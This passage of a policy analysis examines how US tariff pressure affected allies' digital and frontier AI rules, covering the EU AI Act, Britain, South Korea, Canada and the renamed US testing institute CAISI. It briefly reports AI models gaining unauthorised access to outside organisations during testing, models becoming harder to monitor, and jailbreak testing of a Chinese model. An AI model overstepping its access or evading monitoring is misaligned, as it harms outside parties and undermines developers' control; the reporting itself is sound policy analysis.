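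Pre-release testing could conflict with Article 3.4, which bars Malaysia from making companies give access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business. A regulator may still demand source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for a specific investigation, inspection or examination. But a rule that every frontier model must pass a government test before release looks more like a general condition. It is also unclear whether the exception covers a model's weights, the numbers it learns during training, because they are not source code in the ordinary sense. A regulator that tested models through the same interface customers use, without asking for the weights, would be less likely to breach the article.

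Malaysia must also consult the United States before entering a new digital trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". This clause alone is unlikely to keep Malaysia out of an agreement on frontier AI risk, which would probably not count as a digital trade agreement.

### Keeping the threat after a deal

The Malaysian agreement still lets either side impose additional tariffs to remedy unfair trade practices, protect its economic or national security, or "for other similar reasons". Malaysia's concession therefore does not secure its lower tariff. Larger partners have the same problem. On 25 June 2026, the EU gave final approval to a trade deal that caps most tariffs on its exports at 15 percent. The next day, Trump threatened 100 percent tariffs over digital services taxes and said they would override trade deals "whether implemented, signed, or not" (Stan 2026, *Trump threatens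 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*).

In late 2025 the US commerce secretary also suggested that the EU could get a better arrangement on steel and aluminium tariffs if it rolled back digital rules that its trade deal with the US did not cover, according to Giardini. The steel tariffs were imposed under Section 232, which leaves a president free to make such offers.

The Supreme Court weakened this method on 20 February 2026, when it struck down the IEEPA tariffs. Customs officers stopped collecting them four days later. The president lost the power to use an emergency declaration to set a different tariff for each country at once, a power that had made threats over digital rules easy to issue. The ruling also removed the tariffs that countries had made deals to reduce.

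Trump replaced them the same day with a 10 percent surcharge under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which is meant for serious balance-of-payments problems. The law caps the surcharge at 15 percent, does not let a president single out countries, and limits it to 150 days unless Congress extends it. For a while, countries that had made concessions were hardly better off than those that had not. Manak counts 66 trading partners whose rate fell because their April 2025 tariff had been above 10 percent, while some countries that had negotiated lower rates faced higher duties on some products.

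By the end of July the administration had imposed new tariffs on 60 countries. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia among 60 nations hit by new 10pct US tariff* (2026) reports that the Trade Representative justified them by these countries' failure to ban imports made with forced labour. Three days earlier, Jordan had signed a deal for a 10 percent rate instead of the 12.5 percent that some countries could face, according to International Trade Insights' *Reciprocal Trade Agreement*. Washington was also using Section 301 against industrial overcapacity. In November, Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had given a range of 18 to 25 percent for his country. Free Malaysia Today's *Kadar tarif* (2026) reports that he planned to negotiate into early 2027 to keep the total at or below the 19 percent in Malaysia's deal.

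Tariffs based on forced labour and overcapacity give other governments a reason to bargain again, and Washington can ask for digital concessions in return, even though neither issue concerns digital rules. The main thing Washington has lost is speed. None of these powers seems to let Trump impose an immediate 100 percent tariff on everything a country exports, because Section 122 caps tariffs at 15 percent and Sections 232 and 301 require investigations first. The first Trump administration investigated eleven digital services taxes, so officials could draw on that work. They would have no earlier investigation of a new AI law to draw on, and a government considering one would probably have months of warning before a Section 301 tariff took effect.

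### What four governments did

Canada is the clearest example of a country giving way to US pressure. Trump had singled out its 3 percent digital services tax in a memorandum, and Canada rescinded the tax in June 2025 so that trade negotiations could continue. It got little in return. USTR's list of deals, which runs to August 2026, includes none with Canada. The case shows that American pressure can make a close ally abandon a digital law, though this law was a tax, not a safety rule.

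Brazil resisted more, although it reportedly delayed a bill for a digital services tax during trade negotiations before introducing it in July 2025. In September 2025 its government sent Congress a separate bill on competition in digital markets, with duties for large platforms modelled partly on the EU's. The judiciary committee of the US House of Representatives complained that the bill would apply mainly to American platforms. The Trade Representative was investigating Brazil under Section 301, including its policies on digital trade and electronic payments. Trump had also imposed an IEEPA tariff specifically on Brazil, which he justified partly by Brazilian court orders against American social media companies. That tariff ended with the Supreme Court's ruling. Brazil had not withdrawn the competition bill when CSIS reviewed the case in early 2026.

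South Korea tried to avoid a confrontation by designing its platform bill around fairness between platforms and the merchants who use them, a narrower aim than the Digital Markets Act's, but American officials still objected. In a joint fact sheet in November 2025, Seoul promised that American companies would not face discrimination or "unnecessary barriers" under its digital laws, including platform regulation. CSIS treats South Korea, along with Brazil, as evidence that tariff threats work less well on larger economies. The Korean case supports that view only weakly, because Seoul had made a written promise and still had not passed the bill. South Korea also depends heavily on American goodwill. When Trump threatened in January 2026 to raise tariffs on the country to 25 percent over slow progress on a promised investment law, the ruling party announced that it would pass the law within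 weeks, and he withdrew the threat.

The EU has kept its two platform laws, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, and the European Commission insisted that they were not up for negotiation. In its August 2025 joint statement with the United States, the EU promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" and not to adopt network usage fees, which would make streaming services and other heavy users pay internet providers for traffic. The Commission did fine Google €2.95 billion, Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million, but it reportedly delayed the fines because of trade tensions. Benson wrote that the EU had also indicated it might soften how it implements the rules. A government can thus refuse to change a law but enforce it more cautiously, which outsiders would find harder to detect than a repeal.

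Washington also punished individuals over EU digital law. On 23 December 2025, the State Department announced visa bans on five people. Only one had been an EU official: Thierry Breton, the former commissioner responsible for digital policy. The other four led private organisations that campaign against online hate or disinformation. CSIS instead dates the bans to January 2026 and describes all five as European officials who helped to draft the two platform laws. Visa bans impose no trade costs, but they could discourage people from working on rules that Washington dislikes. Giardini notes that the United States had earlier restricted the visa of a Brazilian judge over alleged online censorship.

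The United States has threatened tariffs over digital rules much more often than it has imposed them. Digital Watch's *Digital rules dispute deepens as US administration avoids trade retaliation* reports that American officials paused or cancelled trade talks with Britain, the EU and South Korea over digital rules but avoided retaliation that could hurt the American economy. Britain still had its digital services tax after signing its May 2025 trade deal. An ally willing to tolerate uncertainty and stalled negotiations may therefore be able to keep a digital rule, at least if it has a large market or something else Washington wants.

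### Measuring the effect on digital policy

Individual cases may mislead because journalists and analysts notice a dramatic withdrawal more readily than a bill that nobody introduces. Giardini's study for Global Trade Alert takes a broader view, using the Digital Policy Alert, a database of government actions on digital policy worldwide. The database had 2,428 entries for the eight months before Trump's February 2025 memorandum and 2,328 for the eight months after, a fall of about 4 percent.

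Activity fell much further in the areas that Washington complained about most. The number of developments in direct digital taxation dropped by more than half, and new restrictions on moving data across borders fell by about a quarter. Among these restrictions, binding laws and enforcement actions declined more than non-binding guidance, as one would expect if governments were trying not to provoke Washington. Besides Canada, Giardini mentions Pakistan, which suspended a 5 percent tax on foreign digital companies in July 2025, and India, which removed a 6 percent levy on digital advertising in April.

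Giardini does not claim that American pressure caused these changes, and the study could not show it, because it has no comparison group of countries that escaped the pressure. It also cannot separate the effect of digital threats from that of Trump's tariffs on nearly the whole world, which fall in the later period. Some governments were already changing course before Trump returned to office. India, for example, had removed another digital levy in 2024. Counting entries also gives a minor tax notice the same weight as a major law. Still, a general slowdown in digital regulation would not explain why activity fell sharply in the most contested areas while the total hardly changed.

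The study found less effect on AI rules than on taxes or data. Giardini expected AI rules to feature in future negotiations, but the deals available by December 2025 dealt with AI policy mainly in technology agreements with Japan, South Korea and Britain. In those agreements, the governments said they intended to promote "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" but named no safety law that a partner had to change.

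## What happened to allies' frontier AI rules

A binding agreement on frontier risk would rely on national laws, since governments can order a developer to test a model or fine it for hiding an accident. When Trump returned to office, the EU had adopted such a law, and South Korea's parliament had passed one a few weeks earlier. Britain had promised a bill, and Canada's had just died in parliament. By December 2026, the EU was enforcing its rules for the most capable models and the South Korean law was in force, but Britain still had no bill.

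The United States was threatening most of the world with tariffs in 2025, so almost any AI law delayed that year can look like a result of American pressure. The most convincing evidence would be a stated American demand about a particular rule, followed by a change to that rule, as happened with Canada's digital services tax. Evidence is weaker when officials say only that trade or relations with Washington influenced them, and weaker still when a change only coincides with the pressure. Governments also had their own reasons to loosen AI rules, above all worries about competitiveness, and domestic and American companies lobbied them to do so.

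### The EU's duties for the most capable models

News reports often conflate two parts of the EU's AI Act. Only the part on general-purpose models deals directly with frontier risk, and it includes extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The other part covers high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications.

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as risk that comes specifically from the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and has a significant effect on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to things like public health and security (definition reproduced with *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model (including by trying to make it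 misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. Systemic risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act's approach is very close to what governments discussed at Bletchley and Seoul, but it is legally binding.

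The Act states these duties briefly, and a voluntary code of practice supplies the detail. A developer can show that it complies by following the code or in another way. One of the code's commitments concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. It must also give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power. Assigning these responsibilities matters because if no one at a company owns a risk, no one has a clear duty to stop a dangerous release.

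Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several European governments to oppose the code's adoption. Companies also complained, and in July the Commission issued guidance meant to counter criticism of the regulatory burden, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). But the Commission still published the code that month and approved it on 1 August. The underlying duties took effect the next day, as planned.

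Most of the relevant developers signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and complained about the rest, especially copyright. So at least one American company that strongly objected to the code found its frontier safety provisions easiest to accept.

The EU adopted the code despite the United States' main demand that it not do so. The code changed between its first draft and the final text, and the American letter may have influenced some of the wording. But developers and civil society groups were commenting on the same drafts, so it is hard to attribute any particular edit to the United States.

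### What the digital omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the digital omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, in November 2025. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to apply.

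The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists scoring exams, sorting CVs, deciding who gets a loan, and robot-assisted surgery among high-risk uses. Mistakes in these systems can ruin someone's career or injure a patient. But the systems need not be near the frontier, and an agreement on biological weapons or loss of control could omit rules on them.

| Part of the AI Act | Effect of the omnibus |
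|---|---|
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security for models with systemic risk | Kept; in force since 2 August 2025 |
| Deadline for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | Kept at 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models | Kept; began on 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and exams | Delayed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
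| High-risk AI in products already under EU safety law | Delayed to 2 August 2028, with fewer duties for machinery |
| Labelling of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | Delayed to 2 December 2026 |
| Banned practices | Extended to cover "nudifier" apps and child sexual abuse material |

The omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models unchanged, disappointing developers who had expected it to loosen them, according to HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking*. It even strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the office gained exclusive authority over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and clearer powers to inspect companies remotely and on site.

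The high-risk delay had ordinary reasons. Companies were supposed to rely on technical standards to show that they complied, and the law firm Orrick says problems with those standards helped drive the extension. The European Commission attributed its proposal to implementation problems raised in consultations during 2025. European industry had also lobbied hard. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk duties and the duties for general-purpose models. They eventually got a 16-month delay for most of the high-risk duties, but no delay for the general-purpose model duties.

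There is also some evidence of American influence. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the Commission was considering softening the Act under pressure from large technology companies and the Trump administration. It quoted a senior EU official saying that Brussels had been "engaging" with the administration on adjustments to the AI Act and other digital rules. The official's statement links the adjustments to Washington by more than coincidence, but it does not show whether the Commission would have kept the old deadline if Washington had said nothing. The missing standards suggest that it would not have.

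The choice of what to delay also counts against American pressure as the main cause. The omnibus delayed the high-risk duties, which fall on many European businesses, including banks, manufacturers and medical suppliers. It kept the duties for systemic-risk models, which fall mainly on a handful of American developers, although a Commission trying to appease Washington would have had good reason to concede those. One can object that American companies also sell high-risk products such as hiring software, and that developers who had already signed the code had less to gain from a late reprieve. Even so, the omnibus looks much more like relief for European industry than a concession to American AI developers.

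The Commission had earlier dropped another AI proposal, a directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. It announced the withdrawal in its work programme of 11 February 2025, the day Vance spoke in Paris. The timing is very weak evidence of US pressure, because officials cannot have written the programme in response to the speech, although they knew the new administration's views by then. Their stated reason was that they saw no prospect of agreement among member states and the Parliament.

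### How the EU enforces the rules

The AI Office could not punish developers of general-purpose models during the first year of their duties. Instead, it held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which it still treats as its first tool, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. But in March 2026 an official said that larger developers had been hesitant to share information, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

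Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand information, require access to a model for evaluation, and order a developer to reduce risks. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 1 September, the Commission announced that more than 30 companies had received requests, which it can follow with a formal investigation (AFP report in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). The Commission did not name the companies, but Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

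The figure of 30 probably overstates how many companies had to answer detailed questions about frontier risk. A Commission spokesman said that the questionnaires mostly concerned safety and copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* treats these topics separately and describes the requests to more than 30 companies as concerning copyright. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents general-purpose AI developers, says that those with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Most likely, many companies got questions about copyright and documentation, and a smaller group also had to explain its safety and security practices.

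The requests followed incidents that two AI developers disclosed in July. OpenAI said that during security testing its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models. Anthropic said its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to its earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act. The notification suggests that the reporting duty had some practical effect before the Commission could fine anyone.

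On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that developers should "get their house in order" and that the EU could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen 2026) reports that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. The remark was aimed at American companies, less than three months after Trump had threatened 100 percent tariffs over digital services taxes. The Commission would probably not have made it if it were afraid to mention frontier rules where the US government would hear.

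In November the Commission took a milder step than a fine and sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes these questions and an open letter from several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories urged EU leaders to proceed to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as those about computing power and test results.

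Checking those claims takes specialists, and the AI Office has few. Of its 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The research group Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports. The Act also generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it is unclear how far it covers the Hugging Face break-in. This gap matters because a model that escapes during testing is one of the clearest examples of loss of control.

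Fear of American retaliation could still be slowing enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation, based on more than 20 interviews, which found that worries about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation and that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement. It also found that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate more, given the possible economic and geopolitical costs if other countries did not follow. The geopolitical costs presumably include conflict with the US government, but they come third or fourth on the list of causes.

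The omnibus may have made enforcement more vulnerable to trade pressure in the long run because it gave more of the supervision to the Commission, which also negotiates trade for the EU. An independent national regulator can ignore a tariff threat more easily than officials whose colleagues are trying to get that tariff lowered. In 2025, the Commission reportedly delayed its platform fines because of trade tensions, and it could also delay its first fine for a frontier developer.

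### Britain's missing bill

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. After Labour won, the King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's legislative plans, said ministers would seek to establish suitable legislation but listed no AI bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he would legislate within the next year. He did not, but his plan would have made the voluntary testing commitments from Bletchley and Seoul legally binding and given the British safety institute more independence.

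The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align with the Trump administration. Its sources, unnamed Labour figures, said the bill had originally been due before Christmas. Ministers also feared that regulation could make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The report is the best evidence in any of these cases that relations with Washington delayed a frontier AI law. But it describes a government anticipating what Washington might dislike, and no published document contains an American demand that Britain drop the bill.

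By June 2025 the explanation had changed. The Guardian reported that Kyle now planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which meant waiting at least another year. Musicians, authors and many members of the House of Lords had spent months fighting the government over AI companies' use of copyrighted work, and ministers needed to respond to them. Adding copyright to a fairly narrow safety bill was bound to slow it down, regardless of what the US government thought.

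In September 2025, during Trump's state visit, the US and British governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum on AI, quantum computing and nuclear power, and agreed that their safety institutes would work together. American technology companies also announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain. The memorandum included no request that Britain give up its frontier bill, but ministers now had more to lose by passing it, because a law imposing duties on the most capable models would apply mainly to the companies that had just promised to invest.

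The technology deal was to take effect alongside progress on the wider US-UK trade agreement. Washington suspended it in December 2025, and press reports attributed the decision to American frustration over issues such as food standards and the digital services tax. Britain had by then delayed its frontier AI bill for a year, but it still lost the deal, at least for a time, over other matters. Giving up an AI safety law in advance seems to have done little to protect Britain.

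A UK parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to a December 2026 article in Business Quarter, and he is seeking them through his proposed Manchester Compact. That order is sensible in that a country with few frontier developers can do little alone, but it leaves Britain asking others for commitments it has not put into its own law. Legislation has been delayed for two years under two prime ministers. The wish to please Washington explains some of the early delay, but it is hard to say how much of the later delay it explains.

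### South Korea and Canada

South Korea's AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 and took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026. Most of it covers support for the AI industry, labels for AI-generated content, and AI with a large effect on people's lives. One article applies to models whose training computation exceeds a threshold, which the government set at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Developers of these models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report to the science ministry on how they have done both. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea.

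South Korea's law is lenient. The government added technical conditions to the computing threshold and said when the law took effect that no existing model met all of them. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is negligible for a company that spends billions on training, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Domestic politics can easily explain this leniency, since Korean start-ups had complained that they were not ready and the government wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers.

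In the November 2025 joint fact sheet, South Korea made promises to Washington about network usage fees and platform regulation, but the text does not mention the AI Basic Act. Trump threatened to raise tariffs days after the Act took effect, but he cited a delayed investment law. American officials may have objected to the Act in private, and American industry groups did criticise parts of it. Still, South Korea put a frontier rule into force during a tariff dispute without any known penalty.

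Canada had a more ambitious plan, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, and the government later proposed amendments to cover general-purpose systems. Canadian critics said the draft was vague and left too much to later regulations, and that ministers had consulted too little. The bill died in committee when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament on 6 January 2025, two weeks before Trump took office.

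Trump's second administration therefore did not cause the Canadian law to fail, but its role in Canada's failure to replace the law is harder to judge. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said the next month that the country would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation, and that neither the United States nor China wanted to accept constraints. A government that does not want to regulate alone would reason this way, and Solomon could have reached the same conclusion without any tariff threat. Canada continued to rely on its 2023 voluntary code for advanced generative AI. According to Uuk, it has since proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, so its caution at home did not stop it from seeking rules abroad.

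### Platform rules and frontier safety rules

Here is how the cases compare, with the strongest evidence of American influence on a frontier rule at the top.

| Rule | Public US demand about it | What happened | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's frontier AI bill | None known | Repeated delays; unnamed Labour sources cited alignment with Washington | Investment, copyright dispute, changes of leadership |
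| EU code of practice | Yes, a letter opposing adoption | Adopted; wording changed during drafting | Lobbying by companies and civil society |
| Canada's AI and Data Act | None known | Died before Trump took office; not replaced in 2025 | Weak draft, suspended Parliament, reluctance to regulate alone |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | None in the 2025 fact sheet | In force on schedule, with a delay to fines | Start-ups' complaints, industrial policy |

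If the EU's high-risk duties were a frontier rule, their delay would rank just below the British bill, because an official mentioned talks with Washington. But in no case did a country clearly retreat from a frontier safety rule that the US had openly demanded it change. Taxes and platform rules look different. Canada repealed its tax, South Korea did not pass its platform bill, and the EU reportedly held back fines.

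Money explains much of the difference. A digital services tax takes revenue from American companies every year, and the Digital Markets Act forces them to change profitable parts of their business. The EU's frontier duties mostly require a few rich developers to do more thoroughly what they already say they do, and most of them agreed to the code. American trade officials have less reason to use their leverage against these duties, especially since companies would still face similar ones in California if the EU dropped them.

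Frontier AI rules have survived so far partly because they have cost little. If enforcement becomes expensive, Washington might treat the AI Act as it treats the Digital Markets Act. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, a 3 percent fine would be $1.5 billion, and a recall could cost it much of its European business.

The comparison also leaves out any frontier bills that ministers quietly decided not to introduce, and Washington had only a few frontier laws to attack. The British case suggests that American pressure may do more to stop governments writing such laws than to make them abandon existing ones. This matters for a binding agreement, which would have only one large market with enforceable duties, a lenient Korean law, and voluntary promises in Britain and Canada to build on.

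## Joint testing: the renamed US institute and the international network

Joint testing, the second rung of the ladder of cooperation, demands much less of governments than a law on frontier models, and it doesn't require any company to change its product. It should survive better than most kinds of cooperation under an American administration that dislikes regulation, and it largely has. In July 2026 the United States was still a member of the network, and it tested a Chinese model jointly with Britain. But Washington had changed its institute's purpose in 2025, and in 2026 it restricted what the institute could publish and gave an intelligence agency the leading role in pre-release testing.

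### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. According to NIST, the institute's May 2024 strategy had two core principles, that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. The institute wrote guidelines, tested models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and brought foreign institutes together, but it had no power to regulate.

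The US institute's future looked doubtful as soon as Trump returned to office. In February 2025, the press reported that Vance's delegation to Paris would include none of the institute's technical staff. Later that month, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) described the reaction to reports that the administration was targeting NIST.

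On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI. In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The statement also lists CAISI's tasks, which overlap with the old institute's work more than Lutnick's language suggests.

| | Changes in the institute's mission, June 2025 |
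|---|---|
| Dropped | The word "safety" and the principle that the benefits of AI depend on it; public safety and individual rights as aims alongside national security |
| Kept | A home in NIST; voluntary agreements with developers; guidelines for industry; tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Added | Comparing American AI with that of adversaries; looking for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems; opposing foreign regulation of American technology; securing American dominance of AI standards |

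Most of the work on frontier risk therefore continued, at least on paper. The largest gap is loss of control. CAISI is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The statement mentions covert and malicious behaviour only as something to look for in adversaries' systems. But the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 showed that American models can also act against their makers' intentions.

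Observers disagreed about how much the renaming mattered. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. CAISI's list of tasks supports MacKenzie's view that there was continuity in what it would test, but also Carvao's view that its reasons for testing had changed.

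### A testing body with a part in the trade dispute

The last task in the statement is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Trump made much the same complaint in his February 2025 tariff memorandum, so by assigning this task the Commerce Department gave a scientific testing body a role in the trade dispute.

CAISI cannot impose a tariff or open a Section 301 investigation, but it has technical knowledge that trade negotiators lack. If the EU required developers to run a particular test for biological risk, CAISI's scientists could advise American negotiators on whether the test measured anything useful. A well-founded scientific objection would give the negotiators a stronger case than a complaint that the test was burdensome, and sometimes the criticism would be right.

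Trust is the harder problem, because CAISI now has a formal duty to resist some European rules. The EU belongs to the network, and its AI Office enforces the AI Act's duties on frontier developers. EU officials might reasonably hold something back when they show CAISI an unfinished test. But the same duty gives CAISI a reason to stay in the network, because American companies would face fewer conflicting demands if other governments adopted American testing methods. For now the problem is one of incentives, since no public evidence shows CAISI using what it learned in a joint test against a foreign law.

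### What the AI Action Plan asked for

In July 2025, the administration published its AI Action Plan, a strategy for beating China in AI. Although the plan mainly aimed to remove obstacles to American companies, it kept government testing and assigned much of it to CAISI. CAISI was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with American developers, and to study the risks of using adversaries' AI.

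One of the plan's tasks for CAISI, which had little to do with severe harm, was to "conduct research and, as appropriate, publish evaluations" of Chinese frontier models, checking whether they followed Communist Party talking points and censorship. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quotes the passage in a letter to Lutnick.

In autumn 2025, CAISI published a large study of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It reported that one DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. In November, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. It found that the model was the most capable yet from a Chinese developer but less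 capable than the leading American models.

These studies are useful to anyone deciding whether to use a Chinese model, and a model that helps with malicious requests is dangerous. The studies also help to sell American AI, which the administration wants other countries to adopt, so a foreign government may trust a comparison more if another country's institute took part, as Britain's later did.

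### Testing American models before release

CAISI inherited two agreements that its predecessor had made with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, it also announced agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently give CAISI a version of a model with the safeguards weakened or removed. Otherwise testers might learn only that the model refuses to help with an attack, not what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow work in classified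 settings.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the May agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. The main cause seems to have been a new model, Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic had limited in April because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. According to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), Anthropic's announcement caused alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington. This demonstration of hacking ability probably did more to bring the administration back to pre-release testing than any foreign government or international summit had in two years of declarations.

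The administration then spent May arguing about how much to ask of developers. A draft executive order would have given the government access to the most capable models for 90 days before release, but Trump declined to sign it. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, cut this to a maximum of 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

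Under the order, officials first build classified tests of a model's hacking ability and decide what level makes it a "covered frontier model". A developer can then ask whether its model reaches that level. If it does, the developer is expected to let the government examine the model for up to 30 days, and the two sides choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, for early access. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that the 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. The partners can use their early access to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have the same tool.

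Developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit. A company could therefore refuse to hand over its model, or release it after a bad test result, without breaking the order.

Thirty days is enough for a good deal of automated testing, since a computer can run many simulated attacks at once. It is a short time for repeating a surprising result or for studies that need people, such as measuring whether a model helps novices with laboratory work. But the order covers only hacking, which may limit it more than the shorter review does. CAISI's own agreements still cover biological and chemical risks.

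The order gives the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government systems, more influence than CAISI. The NSA's director helps set the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because no outside expert can catch the agency's mistakes. It recommends that research centres that already do classified work for the government assess the standards, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

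There are good reasons to keep some of the tests secret. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to fail them, and a detailed description of a dangerous ability might help attackers. But secrecy makes it harder for allies to use the results. The United States could share classified findings much more easily with Britain, an old intelligence partner, than with all ten members of the network.

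A White House official said the administration had finalised the tests by 3 August (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The official did not explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results. Five weeks later the White House had still not released the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In September Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, without explaining how the government would monitor them.

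### CAISI in late 2026

In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Commerce officials told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that Fall's appointment had always been temporary, and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run CAISI until they found a permanent director.

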